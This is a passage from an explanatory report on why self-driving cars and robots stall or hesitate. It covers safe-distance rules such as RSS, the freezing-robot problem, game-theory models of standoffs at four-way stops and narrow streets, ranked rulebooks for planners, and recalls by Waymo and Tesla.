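Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. In their extreme case, b_max is infinite, so a car has to treat every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. In the example above, the safe distance would rise to 101 meters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise describes the values as a balance between safety and usefulness that developers can adjust to local expectations.

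The engineering association IEEE publishes the main industry standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions that developers have to make in common driving situations. An overview by IEEE (2022) includes a car traveling between a leading and a trailing vehicle, as a robotaxi does just after merging. Developers have to set a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a maximum response time for the trailing vehicle. These are the same quantities as a, b_min and ρ in the RSS formula, but the overview gives no numbers for them.

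The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." This definition leaves a lot of room for judgment. A driver could certainly accelerate for 2.5 seconds while somebody merges ahead, and a large enough set of recordings would probably contain an example.

In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two numerical assumptions of this kind in regulation. Germany let developers assume that vehicles in front would brake at no more than 10 meters per second squared. Using that as b_max would raise the safe distance in the example from 62 to 69 meters. The UN rules for automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 meters per second squared as an emergency maneuver. By that standard, a planner with a b_min of 6 relies on the driver behind to make an emergency stop in the worst case.

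A later IEEE document (2024) gives guidance on identifying and validating values, but developers still have to do this themselves. Developers also helped write the original standard. In June 2022, the working group had an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber, according to an IEEE status report (2022). It makes sense to involve companies because they have most of the relevant driving data, but the fear of blame that lengthens critical gaps also favors cautious values.

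IEEE's working group says the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, so any allowance for misjudging another car's speed adds to the distances above.

### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also run out of room because it misjudges how people will respond to it. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots moving through crowds and described the "freezing robot" problem. The robot predicts the area each person might occupy over the next few seconds, and this area grows the further ahead it predicts. In a dense crowd, these areas eventually cover every path, so the planner finds no safe way forward and the robot stops or makes a pointless detour.

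More accurate predictions make the areas smaller, but Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even with exact information about where each person intends to walk. If a group approaches shoulder to shoulder, there is no space between them, so the robot looks for a way around. Real people would often move aside to let it through. The planner doesn't account for this because it predicts each person's path as though the robot weren't there.

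Trautman tested several robot planners over 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, even with almost one person per square meter. Trying to keep out of everyone's way was not always safe either, and in one run the robot hit a wall.

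A robot's performance can suffer well before the robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper argues for defining the problem more broadly, to include overcautious behavior such as a self-driving car creeping across an intersection.

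Dense freeway traffic resembles the group walking shoulder to shoulder. If a planner predicts that the driver behind will hold a steady speed whatever happens, it treats a 40-meter gap as fixed. But that driver might slow down on seeing a turn signal, which would widen the gap. Planners that model other drivers' reactions can take this into account.

But better predictions do not help if the car also has to satisfy a worst-case rule. Suppose the planner correctly predicts a 99 percent chance that the driver behind will ease off. Under RSS the robotaxi still cannot enter unless the merge would be safe even if that driver accelerated during the response time and only then braked. This is less pessimistic than planning for a driver who never reacts, because RSS assumes that the driver will eventually brake.

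Engineers can tell the two causes apart in simulation by giving a stuck car perfect predictions, including how others would respond to its movements. If the car then merges, its predictions were the problem. If it stays on the ramp, the cause is probably a safety rule or the values used in it.

### The case for worst-case rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew that a safety rule could make a car useless. They rejected a stricter rule that would let a car change lanes only if it disturbed no one else, because that would block traffic. They still wanted a fixed rule, mainly because engineers can check one.

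Test driving is a slow way to prove that a car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, and calculated that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate that rate. After any change to the planning software, it would have to start again. With RSS, engineers can instead prove that a car following the rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold.

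The proof starts with a car that sets off only when its distance is safe. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at b_min or harder. The formula guarantees that it will either return to a safe distance or stop without a collision. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe, so the proof covers the whole trip. The planner can also check each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

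*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) took this further by formalizing RSS in KeYmaera X, software for checking proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. It proved that cars following the lengthwise part of the rule do not collide, then converted the model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof.

The rule also makes it easier to assign blame. Suppose a robotaxi merges and the vehicle behind hits it. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible if the robotaxi entered with a safe distance behind it and the driver failed to brake, but the robotaxi is responsible if it cut in with less. Investigators could settle this from recorded positions and speeds. If the robotaxi had instead merged because its planner estimated a 0.3 percent chance of collision, investigators would have to decide whether the estimate was sound and whether 0.3 percent was acceptable,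 which is much harder.

These are good reasons to have a rule, but they do not justify any particular level of caution. The proof is as valid at 62 meters as at 32. If a driver brakes less than b_min, or the car in front brakes harder than b_max, the guarantee no longer applies. Choosing good values requires evidence of how real drivers brake and react, and a decision about which rare behavior to leave out.

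### Merging on real freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that employees and their guests had already had them for more than a year. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company stopped the rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and that service was returning in late July. California's freeway ban led to a second nationwide halt in November 2026, which *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also attributed to construction zones. The public had access to freeway rides for roughly ten months in total, and neither halt was about merging.

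The limited crash data show no clear sign of reckless merging. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved driverless Waymo cars and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In only one did a moving Waymo hit someone and possibly share the blame, and that person was a child near a school. However, Waymo had no public freeway service for about the first three months of that period. In Santa Monica, an SUV hit a Zoox that was changing lanes, but the crash report didn't show whether the Zoox had cut the SUV off.

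Several Waymo cars have stopped at or near ramps because of limits on where they could drive, not because they couldn't find a gap. In April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), seven of them met a road closure in San Francisco that they could get around only by taking the freeway. They did not have permission to use it without a human driver, so they stopped and blocked other traffic. Waymo said it resolved the problem within 30 minutes. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area because of construction and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until it was towed.

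The most serious case happened in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles joined the freeway and got around it safely. After a little over two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to the hospital. The stop made merging difficult for other drivers, who had about 30 meters to get up to speed and change lanes, though the Waymo itself had not failed to merge.

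None of these accounts reports how large a gap robotaxis accept when merging from ramps, how often they reach the end of the ramp without merging, or how hard the drivers behind them have to brake. Without those figures, we cannot tell whether Waymo's planner needs anything like the 5-second gap in the example.

The evidence is better on how people merge in front of robotaxis. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used highway recordings from Waymo's cars. Human drivers left a median gap of 7.6 meters when they cut in ahead of a Waymo, compared with 9.6 meters ahead of another human driver. About 68 percent of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo left less than 10 meters, compared with 52 percent of those ahead of human drivers. The difference remained after the researchers matched the cases by speed, but it was small compared with the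 normal variation between drivers.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that people have learned to expect cautious driving from these cars and take advantage of it, although the recordings can't show what the drivers were thinking. If this explanation is right, a robotaxi that drops back to restore a 62-meter safe distance after each cut-in will keep making room for the next driver to cut in.

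## Four-way stops and narrow streets: how mutual yielding becomes a standoff

Unlike traffic at a merge, cars at a four-way stop are all stationary or nearly so, and the drivers have to settle among themselves who goes next. Most American states have similar rules for this. Every driver must stop completely, and whoever arrived first goes first. If two cars arrive from neighboring approaches at about the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. A driver turning left yields to an oncoming car that is going straight. In California the same order applies when traffic lights go dark, which became important in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

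Human drivers follow this order loosely. They roll through without fully stopping, creep over the line to claim the next turn, wave each other on, and go out of turn if another driver seems slow. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, calls this a "subtle cooperative dance" in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026).

Suppose a robotaxi's software classifies another driver as yielding only if that driver's car is completely still. The driver opposite creeps forward because the robotaxi hasn't moved, and the creeping keeps the robotaxi stopped. After a few seconds the driver goes, but the next driver in line pulls up and does the same. The robotaxi could wait for as long as cars keep arriving.

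According to The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, one of Google's test cars couldn't get through a four-way stop in 2009, when the project that became Waymo was new. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

Google's engineers made their cars inch forward too. In October 2011 they showed footage of a car that yielded at a four-way intersection according to the rules of the road, then advanced a little if the other drivers did not yield in return. Chris Urmson, one of the project's leaders, said the car could not drive in the real world without this behavior. The Jordan Times reported that Google's cars inched forward "decisively" when it was their turn, so that other drivers wouldn't try to go first. Even so, Urmson said in July 2015 that the cars were "a little more cautious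 than they need to be" (Fortune, 2015).

A car can inch forward safely because it can still stop in time. At half a meter per second, a car that responds in half a second and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared stops within about 30 centimeters. It can therefore show that it is about to go before it has to rely on anyone else to stop.

Inching has not solved the problem. Brown, who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, told Stockholm University that they take a very long time to decide at four-way intersections, and that sometimes they then set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. He gave no counts and named no companies, so we can't tell how common the problem is or which companies' cars have it.

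### The encounter as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of these false starts. Two cars reach an intersection together, and each can go or wait. The table gives illustrative delays in seconds.

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | Both lose C | This car loses 0, the other loses 5 |
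| **This car waits** | This car loses 5, the other loses 0 | Both lose 5 |

C is the penalty, in seconds, for both cars setting off at once. If the cars are only inching forward and can easily stop, C might be 10 seconds. If the planner treats a simultaneous start as a near-collision, C might be 100 seconds or far more.

The game has two stable outcomes. In each, one car goes and the other waits, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. A standoff isn't stable in this sense, because either car would save 5 seconds by going. But the table gives no basis for choosing which car should go.

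Now suppose both cars run the same software with the same fixed rule, and each sees a mirror image of what the other sees. If the rule is to wait when in doubt, both keep waiting because nothing changes. If the rule is to go when in doubt, both go, both brake, and both try again. A courtesy term, which makes a planner count other people's delay as well as its own, doesn't help because both cars would have the same term and still make the same choice.

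Two real cars never receive exactly the same sensor data. One may have arrived a third of a second earlier, and it can go first if both planners measure the difference and act on it. But if each planner is set to take priority only when its car arrived at least a second earlier, both will treat a third of a second as a tie.

Software can also break the tie at random. Suppose each car independently moves with probability p in each round, and a round lasts about two seconds. Each car moves alone with probability p(1−p), so exactly one car moves with probability 2p(1−p). On average, breaking the tie takes 1/(2p(1−p)) rounds.

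| Chance that each car moves (p) | Chance that exactly one moves | Expected rounds | Expected false starts | Chance of still being stuck after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 3.1 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 0.03 | 37% |

Two cars that each try to go half the time take about 4 seconds on average to break a standoff, while two that try one time in twenty take about 21. The cautious pair makes far fewer false starts, so engineers have to choose between longer delays and more false starts in the middle of the intersection.

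The penalties in the first table suggest how the two cars might choose. If the other car moves with probability p, going carries an average penalty of pC and waiting a penalty of 5, so the two are equal when p = 5/C. If both cars move with that probability, neither can do better by changing its strategy, at least within a single round. This probability is 0.5 when C is 10 seconds, 0.05 when C is 100 and 0.005 when C is 1,000. In the last case, the average standoff lasts about 100 rounds, or more than three minutes. A planner that treats every simultaneous start as a near-disaster will therefore hardly ever move first, even when a false start at walking pace would do almost no harm.

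The result is different when a cautious car meets a decisive one. If either car moves half the time, the tie takes an expected 2 rounds to break, whatever the other does. The tie therefore breaks just as quickly when the other car has p = 0.05, but the decisive car goes first 95 percent of the time. Human drivers can thus hide a robotaxi's timidity by going ahead of it, but this doesn't happen when two timid robotaxis meet.

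### Priority rules and messages between cars

A fixed priority rule can settle a tie without a false start. When two robotaxis arrive together from neighboring approaches, the one on the right goes and the other waits. This works only if both planners detect a tie. If the left car's planner calculates that its car arrived first while the right car's planner detects a tie, both cars will go. If each planner calculates that the other car arrived first, both will wait. The rule also fails when four cars arrive at once, because each has another on its right.

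When two cars meet head-on in a street too narrow for them to pass, neither is on the other's right, so the rule of yielding to the car on the right doesn't settle who goes first. On hills in California, the driver going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up. On level streets drivers mostly rely on custom, and whoever is closer to a gap in the parked cars usually pulls in.

Cars that could exchange messages could decide which goes first without relying on a custom. Each could send a random number, and the car with the higher number would go first. This would take a fraction of a second and work equally well at an intersection or on a narrow street.

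The cars would still have to allow for lost messages. Suppose a robotaxi may go only after the other car confirms that it will wait. If the confirmation is lost, both cars stay put and each planner goes back to tracking the other car, which causes a delay but no danger. Letting a car go unless the other objected would be quicker, but one lost objection could send both into the same space.

Messages between cars would be less urgent at four-way stops and on narrow streets than in the merges for which Shetty and colleagues recommended them, because the cars are barely moving. A company could start with its own fleet, but a common system would need rival companies to agree on a format and trust what the other cars sent. Such a system also wouldn't help with the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who make up most of the traffic and signal mainly by how they move.

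### How cars misread people who yield

Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied these signals in *The Halting Problem*, which won a best-paper award at a leading human–computer interaction conference in 2023. They used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The researchers relied on videos filmed by enthusiasts testing self-driving cars because companies don't release detailed information about how their cars perform on the road. They examined individual encounters closely instead of counting events across the collection.

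They found that the cars had particular trouble deciding when to yield and recognizing when someone was yielding to them. In one video, a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops right next to them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross just as the car moves off, and they jump back onto the sidewalk.

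Both failures in the game occur here within a few seconds. First the family and the car both wait, and then both go. A driver who understood the wave would have driven on at once, and the family would have crossed behind the car.

In The Conversation, Brown and colleagues also described a car that halted at a four-way stop because another driver was slow to enter the intersection, and one that halted because of a slightly misplaced traffic cone. In the videos, halting was the cars' most common response to an unusual situation.

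People are more likely to film and upload a car that stops for no clear reason than one that drives through, so we can't use the study to estimate how often these failures happen. The videos are also at least three years old. The study is more useful for explaining how the failures unfold.

To make self-driving cars easier to understand, the researchers also identified five elements of movement that drivers use as signals: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine these to make and accept offers, or to show urgency. For example, a car that stops well short of a narrow stretch of road seems to be offering it to the oncoming driver. If it stops right at the entrance, it looks about to drive in, and the oncoming driver may stop too.

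Promptly accepting an offer of the right of way matters as much as making one. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses from the inside, told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode." Other people have to interpret a stopped vehicle, and its uncertainty can create new problems. She argues that it should accelerate quickly when they make space for it.

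### Standoffs on narrow streets

In October 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck on one street. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Cars were parked along both sides of the street, and the Waymo and the Zoox met while travelling in opposite directions, with the Cybercab also caught between the parked cars. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way. The Cybercab tried reversing to make room, but after it had moved back and forth several times, all three were still stuck.

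By this description, the cars were not all yielding, because one was pressing forward while another backed up. That would normally settle an encounter between two cars, but a third car makes it harder. The account does not give the cars' exact positions, but if the Cybercab was behind the Zoox, the Zoox could not have backed up until the Cybercab did, and both would have had to keep reversing until they reached a gap in the parked cars. If the Cybercab drove forward again too soon, it would have closed the space it had just made. A human driver in that position would probably have waved or called out to the others. Robotaxis from different companies had no way to communicate, as 凤凰网 points out.

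Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way encounter of this kind on film, and notes that companies had trained their cars to deal with human drivers, not other robotaxis. Neither account reports how long the cars were stuck or what freed them, so we can't tell whether they needed remote assistance.

Encounters between two robotaxis will probably become more common as fleets grow. If robotaxis make up 1 percent of traffic and cars meet at random, one encounter in 10,000 involves two robotaxis. At 2 percent, four in 10,000 do, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the opportunities for a standoff.

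Austin had another standoff about a week later, but this one began with a driving mistake. A passenger in a Tesla Cybercab reported that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as a second Waymo came up behind it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the passenger's photos, which show the Cybercab boxed in, with no room to back out even if its planner had been willing to reverse.

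A widely shared video from December 2025 shows three Waymos stopped on a steep, narrow residential street in San Francisco. It is also a poor example of excessive politeness, because two of the cars had touched and had good reason not to move right after a collision. One of them was facing uphill and the other was apparently pulling out of a driveway, according to Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. The third was coming the other way and stopped because they were blocking the street. A Waymo employee apparently came to deal with the cars, but Hoodline (2025) could not establish how long they had blocked the street.

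Another San Francisco clip is closer to pure mutual hesitation. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes two Waymos that met on a street with room for only one, then repeatedly tried to edge past each other and hesitated. The report mentions no contact between them. The person who uploaded the clip called it "10 minutes of amusement," though that may not be the actual duration. If the description is accurate, belonging to the same company did not quickly settle which car should back up.

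### Whether people exploit cars that yield

A car that always gives way creates a different problem if people know it will. Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) by comparing crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually wait for a gap because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If they know a self-driving car will stop, they can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball thought this could make city neighborhoods better for walking, but would also slow self-driving cars and make them less attractive to use.

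The same reasoning applies to the values in the first table. If the robotaxi never goes first, the other party loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by waiting, so it should always go. With C at 100 seconds, waiting becomes the better choice once the robotaxi has more than a 5 percent chance of going.

For a pedestrian, C is very large. Someone who thinks being hit is as bad as losing a year of life should step out to save 5 seconds only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in 6 million. Few people could be that confident about any car, and a careful pedestrian would also worry about human drivers in the next lane. A driver who cuts in at low speed risks little more than a dented fender. Exploitation should therefore be more common among drivers than among pedestrians.

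There is some evidence that drivers take advantage of self-driving cars' caution. Alhuraish and colleagues found that people cut in closer to Waymo's cars than to human drivers. Google had a similar problem a decade earlier. MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* reported in 2015 that drivers squeezed into the safe distance Google's test cars left in front of them. To discourage this, Google's cars followed more closely than some driving manuals recommend.

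People on foot have also taken advantage of the cars' caution for reasons other than crossing the road. In downtown Austin, a group surrounded a Waymo for nearly 20 minutes and tried to force their way in, blocking traffic until the police intervened, according to Motor1. This was harassment rather than a dispute over right of way, but a car is easier to trap if it won't push its way out.

Drivers who seem to be exploiting a self-driving car's caution have sometimes misunderstood what it is doing. Edmunds described a ride in an early Google car that stopped before a small intersection because only 80 percent of the car would have fit on the far side. Drivers on the side street thought it was letting them in. Four of them turned in ahead of it, each taking the space it was waiting for, and it didn't move for 90 seconds. They would probably have done the same if a human driver had left that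 space.

The family in Brown's video waved the car on even though it was slowing down for them, which is the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. The Waymo in Austin also did not behave like a car that always yields. Nobody seems to have shown that people step out in front of robotaxis more often as they get used to them. Researchers could test this by filming the same crosswalks every year and comparing how often people make robotaxis and human drivers brake.

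## Traffic law followed to the letter: blocked lanes, solid lines and police officers

A robotaxi can also get stuck when there is nobody to negotiate with. Suppose it is on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid yellow line between them. A delivery van is stopped in its lane with the hazard lights flashing, and the van's driver has gone into a building. The van takes up 2.1 meters of the 3.3-meter lane, leaving 1.2 meters. The robotaxi is 2 meters wide and keeps 0.8 meters away from the van, so it has to cross the line by 1.6 meters to get past.

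If a robotaxi drives 25 meters partly in the oncoming lane at 5 meters per second, it spends 5 seconds there. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 69 meters in that time, so the robotaxi needs to see roughly 95 meters of empty lane before it pulls out, including the 25 meters it drives itself. Most human drivers would look ahead, wait for a gap and go around.

The robotaxi must keep clear of oncoming cars, must not cross the solid line and must not obstruct traffic. The table gives invented scores for how badly each plan would break each of these three rules.

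| Plan | Shortfall in the safety margin to oncoming cars | Time spent blocking the lane | Time spent over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 s | 600 s | 0 s |
| Pull out now, with a car coming | 2 s | 0 s | 5 s |
| Let the car pass, then pull out | 0 s | 15 s | 5 s |

Every plan breaks at least one of the three rules, so a planner that treats them all as absolute rejects every plan and falls back on its default, which is usually to stay stopped. The car then blocks the street for ten minutes. In effect, the planner has ranked the rule against obstruction last, though no engineer may have decided that.

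### Ranking the rules

The alternative is to rank the rules and let the more important ones override the others. Suppose the rule on oncoming cars comes first, the rule on obstruction second and the rule on the solid line third. The planner compares two plans by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Pulling out now does worse than both other plans on the first rule. Those two tie on it, so the planner uses the second rule and chooses to block traffic for 15 seconds rather than 600. It doesn't need to compare times over the line. The robotaxi lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses the line.

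Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out a general version of this method, which they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule r assigns to a possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and grows with the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

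for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Passing the van after the oncoming car has gone does worse on the line rule than waiting does, but it does better on the obstruction rule, which ranks higher, so it meets the condition. Waiting doesn't meet the condition when compared with passing, because it does worse on the obstruction rule and the two options tie on the only rule ranked above that.

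The order can leave some rules unranked against each other. If the rules on obstruction and solid lines were unranked, neither waiting nor passing would count as better, and the planner would need another way to choose. Leaving rules unranked is useful for a company that operates in several countries. It could rank collisions above everything else from the start and decide about solid lines once it knows the local law. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. Ranking two previously unranked rules is one such change, because it settles open comparisons without reversing any already settled.

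Even when the planner can break minor rules, it offers a fairly strong guarantee. If any plan it considers fully satisfies the top rule, the chosen plan does too, even if another plan does better on the lower rules. Among plans that tie on the top rule, it picks the one that violates the second rule least, and so on down the list. If every plan breaks the top rule, it picks the one that breaks it least. But the guarantee covers only the plans the planner considered and the outcomes it predicted. If it failed to detect an oncoming motorcycle, the score of zero in the first column would be wrong.

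A weighted sum of penalties gives a weaker guarantee than a ranking, because enough small violations can outweigh a large one. Weights can reproduce a ranking if each rule is either kept or broken. With six rules, weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 work, since breaking the top rule adds 32 to the penalty and breaking all the others adds only 31. No fixed set of weights can reproduce the ranking if violations can grow without limit, as the time spent blocking a lane can.

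A strict ranking can also make hesitation worse. In the earlier left-turn example, the chance of collision was 0.4 percent for turning and 0.01 percent for waiting. A planner that ranked the raw chance of collision first would wait every time, because waiting is always slightly safer and no amount of delay could outweigh that difference. Engineers can avoid this by counting only the risk above a limit, such as 1 percent. Both plans then score zero on collisions, and the planner chooses between them using a lower-ranked rule. Engineers must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

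Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, studied trips that a car can complete only by breaking some of its rules, such as "always travel in right lane." Their algorithm looks for the path that reaches the goal while breaking the rules least. It samples possible movements at random, connects them into a growing network of paths, and scores the violations along each path using a second structure that tracks the rules. The researchers proved that the result converges to the best possible path, with probability 1, as the number of samples grows. A car in traffic has to act after a fraction of a second, so it gets a good path that isn't guaranteed to be the best. The researchers tested the method in simulation and ran it on a self-driving system for on-demand trips in cities.

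Waiting forever behind a stopped van does not solve this problem, because the car would never arrive. Requiring the car to arrive removes one cause of stalls, but it also puts arriving above every rule the car is allowed to break. Engineers would have to set separate hard limits for rules it must never break, such as not hitting a person.

### When the ranking keeps the car waiting

Ranking the rules isn't enough to get a stopped car moving. If the solid-line rule ranked second and the obstruction rule third, the planner would choose to wait, because waiting would put the car over the line for 0 seconds instead of 5 and break only the lowest-ranked rule.

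This has happened in tests. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranked six rules for driving along a road. The first was to avoid collisions by staying out of a 10-by-4-meter box around every other vehicle. The next three were not to cross the solid line on the right, not to cross the dashed line on the left, and to line up with the lane. The last two set a minimum and a maximum speed. The researchers included the minimum so that the car would stop only if necessary. In one scenario, the planner had to either change lanes or break the speed rule, and it stopped the car because the speed rule ranked below the lane rules. The car in an earlier experiment had the same problem. It stopped behind a parked vehicle until the researchers relaxed its lane-keeping rule.

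In both cases the planner followed its ranking of rules, so a faster computer or a better search would not have helped. Neither ranking included a rule about the traffic behind the car. A minimum-speed rule is a poor substitute, because a car that stops on an empty street breaks it just as badly as one that holds up a bus.

More recent work, such as *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), combines ranking with a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, such as "Do not stay over the line for more than 6 seconds." The paper builds on earlier translations of the rules for interstates and intersections into such languages. Translating a rule requires defining words the law leaves open, such as "obstruct." If the obstruction score started counting immediately, a robotaxi might drive around a taxi that had stopped for ten seconds to drop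 off a passenger.

The software also has to determine whether the van is parked. If the van is the last vehicle in a queue at a traffic light, a robotaxi that pulls out will be stuck in the oncoming lane with no gap to move back into. A human driver looks for hazard lights, an empty driver's seat and a clear road ahead of the van. When the evidence is unclear, a short wait may be right, but the planner's estimated probability that the van is parked should rise if the light turns green and the van doesn't move.

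### What the law allows

Drivers' duty not to block traffic usually gives way to their other duties. Section 22400 of California's Vehicle Code forbids stopping on a road in a way that blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or in compliance with law. Read literally, this exception allows a robotaxi to stay behind a stopped van if passing would mean illegally crossing a solid line, because the stop is then "in compliance with law."

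Many laws avoid this result by allowing drivers to cross the line in certain cases. Florida allows a driver to go left of the center when an obstruction makes it necessary, even in a no-passing zone, if the driver yields to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. In Britain, rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, as long as the road is clear. Both rules give oncoming traffic priority over the line, the same priority that got the robotaxi past the van. A planner that never crosses a solid line is stricter than the law in these places.

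California's section on double yellow lines is less helpful because it lists exceptions for left turns and U-turns but not for passing a parked van. People there drive around vans anyway, and police officers rarely object. Even where the law makes an exception for obstructions, the word "necessary" leaves room for judgment. It is clearly necessary to pass a van with a flat tire, but hardly necessary to pass one whose driver is already getting back in.

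A company can't always program its cars to commit the minor traffic violations that are tolerated in human drivers. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and use a software update to disable a "rolling stop" feature. The feature was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise. It let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if visibility was good enough, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

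Human drivers roll through stop signs every day, many with less care than those conditions required. But each driver decides separately, and a police officer can ignore the violation or write a ticket. Tesla had made the violation a software setting and distributed it to tens of thousands of cars, which made it much harder for a regulator to overlook.

Regulators could reasonably forbid rolling through stop signs and still allow a robotaxi to pass the van, so the recall doesn't show that they would object to passing. A car at a stop sign can obey every rule by stopping, which takes only a second or two longer than rolling through, but the robotaxi behind the van must break at least one of its three rules whatever it does. Still, a company that operates where the law has no exception for obstructions would be wise to get written permission to pass.

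### Somebody has to choose the order

One objection to ranked rules is that somebody still has to decide whether blocking a street is worse than crossing a line, and that person is usually an engineer at the company that owns the car. The engineer can copy any exception stated in the law, but otherwise has to weigh other people's safety and time, and the people stuck behind the car have no say in the decision.

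A written order has the advantage that regulators can read and debate it. The same choices are much harder to find in a set of weights or a neural network trained on driving logs. This is a good argument for publishing the order, but it doesn't show that a particular order is right.

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how a rule that works in one situation can be dangerous in another. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, a software release from August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus and drove on too soon. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behavior and no collisions.

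So the duty not to obstruct traffic had taken priority over the duty to stay stopped. That priority would have been correct behind the delivery van. The duty not to obstruct can't have the same rank everywhere, because it should come before obeying a painted line but after obeying a school bus's stop arm. The remedy changed the ranking for school buses, but violations continued, so the ranking was probably not the only problem.

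The features had also been in the software before August 2025, but the mistake in the order of priorities did no visible harm until a change to the component that predicts other road users began to trigger it. An engineer who reviewed only the list of priorities after the August release would have found no change.

Waymo reported a similar mistake on freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes drives into construction zones to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards," to a failure to recognize the zone, or to both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes seven cases in San Francisco in which cars drove between the cones that closed a lane because they gave too much priority to avoiding something else. In six cases in Phoenix, cars did not recognize signs closing a ramp. Reordering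 the rules could have prevented the San Francisco cases but not the Phoenix ones, because the cars could not apply a rule about closed ramps when they had not recognized the closure.

### Police officers and traffic lights

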